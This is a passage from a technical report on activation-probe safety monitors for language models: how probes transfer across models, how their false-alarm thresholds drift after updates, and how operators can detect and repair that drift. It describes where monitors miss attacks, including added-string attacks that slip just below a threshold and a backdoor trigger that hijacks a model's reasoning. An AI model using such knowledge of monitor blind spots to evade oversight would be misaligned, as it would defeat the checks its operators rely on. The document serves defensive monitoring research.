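rᵢ = arccos((u · aᵢ)/(‖u‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

With 300 anchors, a model of any size yields 300 numbers. Rotating all of a model's activations together, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves the angles unchanged. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on a new model's angles without labelled examples from the new model.

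On average, such probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC's margin over chance (0.5), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would have about 0.84 on another. The AUROC hardly changed for predicting the right answer to science questions (0.994 and 0.992), but it fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Bakker and Louizos judge the transfer mainly by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Since typical angles can differ between models, an operator would still have to set T on benign prompts run through the new model.

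### What updates do to the ranking

An update to the same model is harder to notice because the width usually stays the same, so the old probe still runs. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes after 12 updates to two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven involved fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Duan used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and QLoRA, which does the same for a quantised model.

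Duan combined the updates with four kinds of probe, six layers and five samples of training data, and completed 2,520 of these combinations, or cells. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
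| LoRA, add-on kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, add-on merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning seems to have moved the information the probes used rather than erased it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

The fine-tuning rows in effect describe four add-ons on each of two models, because the five samples of training data overlap heavily and merging an add-on gave almost the same results as keeping it separate. We therefore can't conclude that 43% of fine-tunes ruin a probe, and the exact percentages could be quite different for other fine-tunes. The contrast with quantisation is large enough to hold despite this.

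The kind of probe also mattered. The next table pools all updates, including quantisation.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Large drop | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR | Median change in TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
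| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

Probes for personal information may have degraded most because some of the fine-tunes trained the models to remove such information from text. The high-stakes probe had relatively few large drops in AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% FPR fell the most, so AUROC understated the damage for an operator with a strict limit on false positives.

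Even these TPRs describe what each probe could detect at a given FPR, not how it performs at the old T. Duan doesn't report the FPR at a frozen threshold, so the quantisation results show that the ranking was preserved but don't show whether T still met its FPR budget. Shire and Kim summarise an anonymous 2026 study, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts after pruning, which compresses a model by removing some of its weights.

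### Frozen thresholds after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured the realised FPR directly. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold T for a 1% FPR budget, and then applied the same probe and T to an updated version of the model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

The FPR at least doubled in ten cells, fell by at least half in one, and changed by smaller factors in the other seven. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria. The table shows seven of the 18 cells. A base model has been trained only to predict text, while an instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions.

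| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
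| OLMo-2-7B, first fine-tune to next stage | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the top row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is slightly higher than these two averages give because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) False alarms were more common on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At a nearby layer of the same model, the share of these prompts that raised an alarm rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

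The last row is more worrying for safety because the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter, while the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its former value. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement. This pattern appeared in only one of the 18 cells, so we can't tell how common it is.

Most of the increases in FPR came from the first group of updates, where six of the seven turned a base model into an instruct model. The FPR at least doubled in eight of that group's nine cells. In the second group, where most updates were between instruct versions, it at least doubled in two cells and fell by at least half in one. The first training after the base model may change the scores most. Shire and Kim summarise two anonymous 2026 studies with similar findings. *The Base Case* found that updates to a base model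 moved a 5% threshold more than later updates did, and *Fighting the Drift* found that most of the loss in probe performance appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning.

But Shire and Kim's two groups also differed in prompt format. The first group used plain text, and nearly all models in the second used the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. Either cause could explain the difference between the groups.

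The effect of a model update on the FPR also depends on which activations the probe uses. The main results for the second group average the activations over the user's message, and with that method the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doubled the FPR. When Shire and Kim used only the last position of the formatted prompt, the same update halved it. An operator therefore can't tell from the name of an update whether the FPR will rise or fall.

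They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare kinds of training data. At the worst layer, the FPR was 21 times its target after 25 training steps on safety data, and 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions. Safety training may move the activations of benign prompts towards the side of the probe where harmful ones lie. Each result comes from a single training run. Longer training didn't make the problem worse, contrary to Shire and Kim's prediction, so the check is worth doing even after a short fine-tune.

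### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. An update can move all scores together, as in the earlier example where 4 was added to every score, which changes which inputs trigger an alarm but not the AUROC. Shire and Kim turned Duan's two criteria into a rule for when a monitor needs attention and applied it to 156 combinations of update and layer. The rule flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

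The studies also differ on AUROC itself. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes lowered it by a median of 0.009, about a quarter of Duan's 0.037, and they say they can't explain the gap.

One possible reason is that Duan's probes read only the last token of each prompt. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, the largest AUROC loss in their second group rose from 0.004 to 0.048, close to what Duan counts as a large drop. They also chose a new layer for that test, so the change of position may not be the only cause. Duan also tested six fixed layers for every probe, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they found AUROC losses of up to 0.106.

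The studies therefore have compatible implications for operators. An operator has good reason to repair or replace the probe when AUROC falls, but can't rely on a stable AUROC to show that T still works.

Shire and Kim registered predictions in advance, as dated entries in their private repository, but these did not include the counts of doubled and halved FPRs. They chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores, and classified the 18 cells after seeing all the scores. Of 107 registered predictions, 69 held and 24 failed, and most of those that failed had predicted too large an effect. Those that held include the greater damage from one of the safety datasets and the main tests of the model described below.

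### Base-model probes on distilled and instruct models

An auditor may want to train one probe on a base model and use it on every model derived from that base. Tsatsos tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to each model's instruct version and to a distilled version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

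The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. A simple calculation shows why the rotation did so little harm. Suppose safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

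where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. If the direction rotates by θ and the activations spread equally in all directions, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For 30° that is 87%, so d falls to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90. The real probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the distilled models, more than this calculation predicts. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

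The alarms were less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold of zero, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts when run on the base model, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. Tsatsos had not set the threshold for a target FPR, so these figures can't show how much the FPR would have changed at a threshold set for 1%. Shire and Kim also found that the alarms changed even though the ranking held up.

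*The Base Case* used a threshold with a stated budget. According to Shire and Kim, it tested probes on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and also found that the rankings held but a threshold set for a 5% FPR drifted. Together, these studies make it reasonable to reuse a base-model probe on a closely related successor, provided the operator sets a new T.

### The mean and spread of benign scores

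Shire and Kim explain most of the change in FPR with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model assumes that an old benign score x becomes

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores exceed T.

A model update can shift benign scores as the new prompts did in the earlier bell-curve example, where T was 2.33 for a 1% budget. If the mean again rises by 0.5, the FPR is about 3.4%. If the scores also become 1.2 times as spread out, T is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR is about 6.4%.

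If harmful scores start with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 and change in the same way, the TPR rises from 75% to 93%. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the change keeps all the scores in the same order.

Modest shifts in the mean score can produce the extreme results. If scores follow a bell curve and their spread doesn't change, raising the mean by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the FPR from 1% to 15%, and lowering it by 0.93 would reduce the FPR to about a twentieth of its original value.

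The two-moment model doesn't require a bell curve, because it transforms the actual scores. In the earlier example, two of the 200 benign conversations scored above the 1% threshold of 2.2. Suppose those 200 scores had a mean of 0, and the update raises the mean by 0.5 and multiplies the spread by 1.2. An old score of 1.5 becomes 2.3 and now raises an alarm, while 1.4 becomes 2.18 and doesn't. Ten conversations now score above T, so the FPR is 5%.

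Shire and Kim registered three tests of this model before they had any scores from the second group, and the model passed all three. Its predicted FPR ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. A simpler version that used only the change in the mean was that accurate in 73.0%. Many of these cases were easy because the FPR had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where the FPR had changed more, the full and simpler versions were that accurate 77% and 41% of the time, so the change in spread matters too.

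The statistical model predicts the FPR of the updated scores from the mean and spread of those same scores, so an operator can't use it to forecast an update's effect before running the new model.

### Checking T without new labels

An operator who has stored the benign calibration prompts can run them through the updated model and estimate the new FPR. Shire and Kim's check uses the mean and spread of those prompts' scores before and after the update:

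G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)]/[1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

G is the ratio of the estimated new false positive rate to the estimated old one. The check gives a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is 6.4% / 1% = 6.4, so the check gives a warning.

The next table shows how well several checks identified the cases in which the FPR at least doubled or halved on other benign prompts. It covers the 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group.

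| Check | Damaged cases found | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated FPR ratio, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, including changes in the middle that may not affect the scores near T. It therefore gave a warning for almost half of the harmless updates.

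Counting alarms directly is simpler than calculating G and worked about as well, except with few stored prompts. With 200 benign prompts, G separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the direct count did, as Shire and Kim had predicted. Only about two of the 200 prompts score above a 1% threshold, so the count is very noisy, while the mean and spread use all 200 scores.

About two-thirds of the cases in this test were damaged. If only one update in ten were damaged, half of the warnings from G would be false. That rate seems acceptable, since the operator responds to a warning by recalculating T from scores they already have.

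Neither method measures detection, but the operator can check the TPR with the harmful prompts used before the update, which don't need new labels.

Duan predicts which probes will fail on an updated model without running them on it, using details such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's earlier accuracy. For kinds of update missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not as a substitute for checking them. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, the method could also give low priority to a monitor whose T has drifted badly.

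### Resetting the threshold

The most direct repair is to rescore the stored benign prompts on the updated model and reapply the percentile rule. In the nine cells of Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It required one pass of 1,000 prompts through the updated model and no new labels.

Resetting T doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For Mistral-7B, the TPR was 39.6% before the update. After the update, it was 79.1% with the old T and 35.1% with the new T. With the old T, the monitor seemed to improve only because it was flagging 15% of benign prompts. In most of the other cells, the TPR after the reset was close to its original value or above it.

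Resetting T on a small calibration set still leaves the FPR uncertain. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests a frozen probe on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with T reset on 100 benign prompts for a 5% FPR budget. On new prompts, the FPR was between 4% and 9%. With 100 calibration prompts and 200 test prompts, the combined standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so chance could explain most of that range.

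An operator who wants a guarantee has to apply the rank rule described earlier to the new scores. The stored prompts also have to represent current traffic. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case* restored the FPR only when the benign prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original T. The operator must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because altering a few can change T.

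If the operator hasn't stored any benign prompts, they can take the percentile from live traffic. The operator finds the share of recent traffic that scored above T before the update and sets the new T so that the same share scores above it afterwards. Shire and Kim found that this gave an FPR of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

The method fails when the share of attacks changes. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 harmful ones, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 40%. About 14 prompts score above T, ten of them benign. If the next 1,000 include 50 harmful prompts, about 30 should score above T, but the method still sets T so that only 14 do. T is then too high, and the monitor misses a larger share of the attacks. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's tests, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target,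 and the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

### Keeping the whole FPR curve fixed

One monitor may feed several rules. An operator might block a request at a 0.1% FPR, alert a reviewer at 1% and write a log entry at 10%, and would then have to reset three thresholds after each update. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a way to convert the scores instead, so that the thresholds in those rules never change:

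1. Score a large set of benign cases with the new release.
2. Sort the scores and use each one's rank to estimate the FPR at that threshold.
3. Fit a curve through these points that relates any raw score to an FPR.
4. Convert the FPR to a fixed scale on which 0.1 means 10%, 0.3 means 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%.

If a 1% FPR corresponds to a raw score of 2.2 in one release and 31 in the next, both raw scores are mapped to 0.3. Cisco, where Berlin works, argues that if a customer chooses to block about one in 1,000 requests, retraining the detector shouldn't silently change that to one in 200 or one in 20,000.

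Berlin tested the conversion on a detector of credit-card fraud. After the curve was fitted on about 60,000 benign transactions, target FPRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% produced actual FPRs of 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093% on other transactions. The last figure comes from only 13 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin recommends about 4/(r²p) benign cases for a target FPR p and a relative error r. Keeping the FPR within a quarter of its target therefore takes 6,400 cases for a 1% target and 64,000 for a 0.1% target.

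The reported test showed that the curve was accurate for one version of one detector, but did not check whether it stayed accurate across retrained releases. The method uses only scores on benign prompts, so it should work for activation monitors if the operator can run enough of these prompts through each new model. Like any reset of T, it does not change how the monitor ranks prompts.

### Realigning the activations

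Realignment is meant to restore the ranking. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The operator then applies the frozen probe to A·h instead of the new activation h.

Duan tested this on 216 cells, and realignment repaired all 111 that had lost enough AUROC to need it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is fairly lenient, but typical results exceeded it. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Deliberately mismatched maps made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing the old and new activations correctly.

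A probe can rank inputs as well as it did before the change of model and still have a different FPR at the same threshold. Suppose the map restores the mean of the benign scores but leaves their standard deviation at 0.8 times its old value. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 2.91 above it, and the FPR falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The AUROC doesn't change if the harmful scores shrink towards the same point by the same factor.

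Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes. With a map fitted by regression, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 on all 27. With a map that only rotates and shifts the activations, it missed by that much on 13. None of these probes had lost enough AUROC to need realignment by Duan's standard, so the tests don't contradict Duan's results.

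A simpler correction is to update the mean and standard deviation used to rescale each activation before it reaches the probe. Updating them with the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful, gave an FPR between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Updating them with live traffic containing 1% harmful prompts gave an FPR 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than making no correction in eight of nine cells. The original rescaling was based on an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, so centring it on mostly benign traffic raised the benign scores.

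If the AUROC has fallen, the operator can realign the activations or train a new probe, and then set T on benign prompts scored by the repaired monitor. If only the FPR has changed, resetting T is enough.

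## How much results depend on the calibration sample and the analyst's choices

An operator who resets the threshold T after a model update computes it from one sample of benign prompts. A different sample would have given a different T, and a different layer or set of training examples might have too. A sensitivity analysis measures how much these choices matter. The analyst changes one choice, recomputes T, records the changes in FPR and TPR, and restores the original setting before changing the next choice.

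For an activation monitor, the main choices are the budget, the size of the calibration set and which benign cases go into it, the reference set, the layer and the pooling rule. In training the probe, the analyst also chooses the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the random seed (a number that fixes every random choice in a run). The analyst has to recompute T after each change because a new setting can change the scale of the scores.

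### Sweeping the threshold

In a threshold sweep, the analyst tries many values of T and plots the TPR against the FPR. The local slope of this curve, ΔTPR/ΔFPR, shows how much a small error in T matters. Lowering T slightly flags the harmful and benign cases that scored just below it, so the slope equals the likelihood ratio at T. In the bell-curve example, where harmful scores average 3, the slope is about 12 at a 1% FPR and 1.5 at 5%. Raising the FPR from 5.0% to 5.1% adds only 0.15 percentage points to the TPR.

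Real curves can be much steeper. When Tehabsim and colleagues varied MTK's threshold on Llama-2, the TPR for SAA, the family of added-string attacks mentioned earlier, rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The average slope was 40, so each additional false alarm among the 500 benign test prompts corresponded to an average TPR increase of about eight percentage points.

The AUROC for this family was 0.942. If benign and harmful scores followed bell curves with the same spread, that AUROC would imply a TPR of 73% at the lower FPR and 79% at the higher. The actual SAA scores fell in a narrow band just below T. At the 5% budget, a set with 850 different requests gave almost the same TPR (11.2%), so the miss wasn't due to the original prompts all repeating one request. Without the added string, MTK caught 93.5% of those 850 requests.

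Reporting only the 11.4% would make MTK seem almost unable to detect this attack, while reporting only the 100% would make the problem seem solved. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, the standard error of the FPR is 1.5 percentage points, so two analysts following the same rule could easily end up at opposite ends of the steep part of the curve by chance.

Some low TPRs are less sensitive to the choice of T. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as a stable miss, meaning that a slightly different T would not have changed it. A sweep over T lets the operator see whether a low TPR is a stable miss or depends on the exact threshold. This question comes up often. In 11 of their 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget.

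### Redrawing the calibration set

Suppose an analyst has ten benign prompts, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.5, and five harmful ones, with scores of 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.0. The analyst uses five of the benign prompts to set T for a 20% budget, which allows one of them to score above T, and measures the FPR on the other five. The table shows three of the 252 possible splits.

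| Calibration scores | T | FPR on the other five | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 3.5 | 1.9 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.2, 0.9, 1.6, 2.8, 3.5 | 2.8 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 1.4, 2.3 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% |

Re-partitioning means repeating the split many times and resetting the threshold T each time. The false positive rate averages 33% over all 252 splits, and its spread shows how misleading the result from a single split can be.

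Bootstrapping the test items shows only how much the measured FPR varies at a fixed threshold. The analyst keeps the first split's T of 1.9 and repeatedly draws five test prompts, with replacement, from those scoring 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8. Because T stays at 1.9 in every draw, the analyst doesn't find out that another calibration set would have put it at 2.8.

Re-partitioning changes the calibration and test sets together. To separate the two sources of error, the analyst can keep the test set and redraw only the calibration set, then keep T and resample only the test set. For large samples, the standard-error formula gives both parts. With a 1% budget, in percentage points:

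| Calibration cases | Test cases | Error from T | Error from the test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

In the first row, an analyst who bootstrapped only the test items would report a fifth of the real uncertainty, so the operator should collect more calibration prompts. In the second row, T is probably good but the test set is too small to confirm it, so the operator should collect more test prompts.

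Shire and Kim used the sizes in the last row for their first group of model updates. They pooled the benign prompts, split them again 1,000 times at the original sizes, and reset T each time. With a 1% budget, T was near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 calibration scores, so moving a few prompts between sets could shift it. For the update that raised the FPR most, the increase averaged 17.4-fold, but the middle 95% of redraws ranged from 10.2 to 32.9. In four of the ten cases where the average FPR at least doubled, this range included values below 2, so a single split could have classed them as undamaged. With a 5% budget, about 50 calibration scores lay above T instead of ten, and the range for the largest increase was much narrower, from 4.2 to 6.4.

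They bootstrapped the test items for AUROC, which doesn't depend on T. For the TPR at a fixed budget, they varied both the split and the test items.

All 1,000 redraws in the re-partitioning use the same pool of prompts, so if the pool contains no fiction, none of them will show how fiction affects the FPR. The range reflects only the variation from how that pool is split, and the FPR on new traffic can fall well outside it.

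### Twenty clean examples or a hundred

One recent test seems to suggest that the size of the calibration set hardly matters. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that look at an image and reason in writing before they answer a question. An attacker has trained the model so that a small visual trigger makes it abandon the right answer partway through its reasoning. Honest models also change their minds, but they tend to be uncertain while doing so. The detector therefore computes, for each passage of reasoning,

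belief inertia = H − B

where H is the total uncertainty (entropy) of the model's next-token predictions over the passage, and B is the KL divergence between its answer probabilities after and before. An honest correction might have H = 6 and B = 2, which gives 4. A triggered one might have H = 0.5 and B = 4, which gives −3.5. The detector takes the lowest value among passages that depend on the image and reverses its sign, so that a high score is suspicious. T is normally the 95th percentile of the scores of 50 clean reasoning traces.

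Zhang and colleagues repeated the calibration with 20, 30, 50 and 100 clean traces, keeping the same 100 test items in each split. The true positive rate stayed high but didn't rise steadily with the number of traces. They attribute the variation to how sensitive a percentile is to the sample.

That result is compatible with a guarantee requiring much larger samples. The next table shows the percentile rule applied at a 5% budget. The last column requires assuming bell curves with an AUROC of 0.993, the detector's average on the two datasets used to train the backdoors.

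| Clean traces | Traces above T | Expected FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 10% | TPR at the expected FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9.5% | 39% | 98.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 6.5% | 18% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 5.9% | 11% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.9% | 6% | 97.2% |

In this model, the TPR falls slightly as the sample grows, because a small sample tends to put T too low. More traces help by making the FPR less likely to exceed twice the budget, and that chance falls from 39% to 6%. The size test reported only the TPR, so we should expect a roughly flat result even if the larger samples made false alarms much more predictable.

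The effect of an error in T also depends on how steeply the detection rate changes near T. Nearly all triggered traces score far above T, so a small change in T misses few of them. On Llama-2, the same error would have made the difference between MTK catching about a tenth of the SAA attacks and catching all of them. A few dozen clean examples may be enough to set T when the scores are well separated and the operator can tolerate some extra false alarms.

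Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is within a 5% budget requires at least 59 benign traces, so the usual 50 are too few at any threshold. With 100, the operator could let only one trace score above T instead of five, and the TPR in the model above would fall to about 92%. Gao notes that more calibration data can help certify a threshold, but can't make harmful cases score higher or make future traffic resemble the sample.

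The detector's published uncertainty intervals are also a reason to be cautious about relying on 50 traces. Zhang and colleagues resampled the 200 items in each dataset 2,000 times and recalibrated T each time. For one attack, the AUROC was 0.994, with a 95% interval from 0.984 to 1. The TPR was 99.2%, but its interval ran from 69.7% to 100%.

### Redrawing the reference set

The reference set can affect results more than the calibration set does, because it changes the scores themselves. MTK makes this easy to see. At each layer, it sorts the reference examples by their distance from the new prompt and finds the average position of the k nearest benign ones:

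r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of harmful examples closer than the j-th nearest benign one. Suppose k = 3 and the nearest examples, in order, are harmful, benign, harmful, benign, benign. The benign ones are in positions 2, 4 and 5, so r is 3.67. If a redraw replaces the closest harmful example with one that lies far away, the positions become 1, 3 and 4, and r falls to 2.67. The prompt hasn't changed. MTK then checks whether the sequence of r values across layers is unusual for a benign prompt.

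Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released version of MTK with 50 random seeds. The average AUROC over the attack families varied relatively little. On Mistral, however, the TPR for SAA attacks at a 5% budget ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The seed that MTK's developers had configured for this model gave 100%.

In this first test, the seed determined the reference set, the attack prompts in the test, and how MTK built its outlier detector. To isolate the effect of the reference set, the researchers fixed the other two and redrew only the 1,600 reference prompts. The TPR still ranged from 0% to 100%. They add that, across their results, the variation between reference sets was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so the reference set isn't always the main source of error.

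A few examples in the reference set can change a detector's measured performance. The set for Llama-2 contained three entries labelled harmful that were formatting errors, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 redraws, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary prompts had much less effect. Part of the detector's measured performance on SAA therefore came from faulty data. The errors mainly affected the ranking and don't explain the low TPR at a 5% budget.

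### Replacing reference examples on purpose

Random redraws show that the reference set matters, but not which examples are responsible. To find out which, an analyst can swap chosen examples and keep everything else the same. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. They rebuilt the outlier detector and reset T for a 5% budget each time. The table gives TPRs averaged over three reference sets.

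| Model | SAA: original, control, SAA-like | Other 11 families: original, control, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 55.5%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 78.9%, 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 0.9%, 100% | 56.3%, 55.9%, 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 35.7%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 41.7%, 9.5% |

On three models, the SAA-like examples greatly improved detection of SAA attacks. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, they also lowered detection of the other attack families by six to seven percentage points compared with the control. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was about as poor in the control, so we can't attribute its decline to the SAA-like examples.

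On Mistral, the change didn't improve detection of SAA and cut detection of the other families from 41.7% to 9.5%. This may be because MTK flags anything unusual. SAA prompts had fewer harmful examples near them than benign prompts did on the other three models, but more on Mistral, so the same replacement could push their scores in opposite directions. With only three reference sets, and single sets giving detection rates anywhere from 0% to 100%, the small differences in Mistral's SAA column probably mean little, but the drop for the other families is much harder to attribute to chance.

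An operator who adds reference examples similar to a missed attack has to test every attack family again, with a new T. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, testing only the missed attack would have made the fix look perfect.

### Layer, pooling and regularisation

How an analyst builds and reads a probe can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Shire and Kim report several checks of this in their study of model updates. Most rows in the table give the false positive rate (FPR) after an update divided by the FPR before it.

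| What changed | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget raised from 1% to 5% | FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases | 5 of 18 |
| Worst layer instead of the selected one (Mistral-7B base, v0.1 to v0.2) | 1.01 | 2.89 |
| Last position instead of the average over the user's message (OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tune) | 5.87 | 0.53 |
| Near-duplicate prompts kept together when selecting the probe (same update) | 5.87 | 5.53 |
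| Geometric instead of arithmetic mean over redraws (Mistral-7B, base to instruct) | 17.4 | 16.3 |

The choices of layer and position could reverse a conclusion, while the last two choices hardly mattered. The Mistral base update seems harmless at the selected layer, but at the worst layer it nearly tripled the false alarms. Changing the position turned an almost sixfold increase for OLMo into a decrease, but Shire and Kim also selected the layer and regularisation again for that test, so the position may not be the only cause.

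The drop in the number of cases exaggerates the effect of raising the budget from 1% to 5%. The five cases that dropped out had ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at a 1% budget and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%, a moderate decrease that took them below the cut-off of 2. Reporting the ratios as well as the counts avoids this exaggeration.

Averaging over seeds can hide a similar threshold crossing. After one fine-tune, the AUROC of one of five probes fell by 0.055, exceeding Duan's 0.05 cutoff for a large drop, but the average drop across the five stayed below the cutoff.

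The strength of the probes' regularisation affected which of the two realignment maps described earlier did better, the one fitted by regression or the one limited to a rotation and a shift. With the strong penalty that Shire and Kim selected for their probes, the rotation map kept the FPR closer to its target than the regression map did on 2 of 7 updates. With the software's much weaker default penalty, it did so on 6 of 7. A study that used only the default could therefore have recommended the rotation map instead of the regression map.

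An analyst who changes one choice at a time can miss this kind of interaction. Suppose the analyst compares the two repairs at the default penalty, then varies the penalty using only the better one. The analyst would not learn that the better repair depends on the penalty. Testing every combination would show this, but six choices with five options each make 15,625 combinations. A practical compromise is to test pairs of choices that seem likely to interact, such as the layer and the pooling rule.

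### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

Reporting only the best result from a sensitivity analysis tends to overstate performance. Suppose 50 settings all have a true TPR of 50%, and an analyst measures each on its own 100 harmful cases. The standard error is five percentage points, so the best of the 50 will typically show a TPR of about 61% by chance. If all the settings share one test set, their errors tend to be correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

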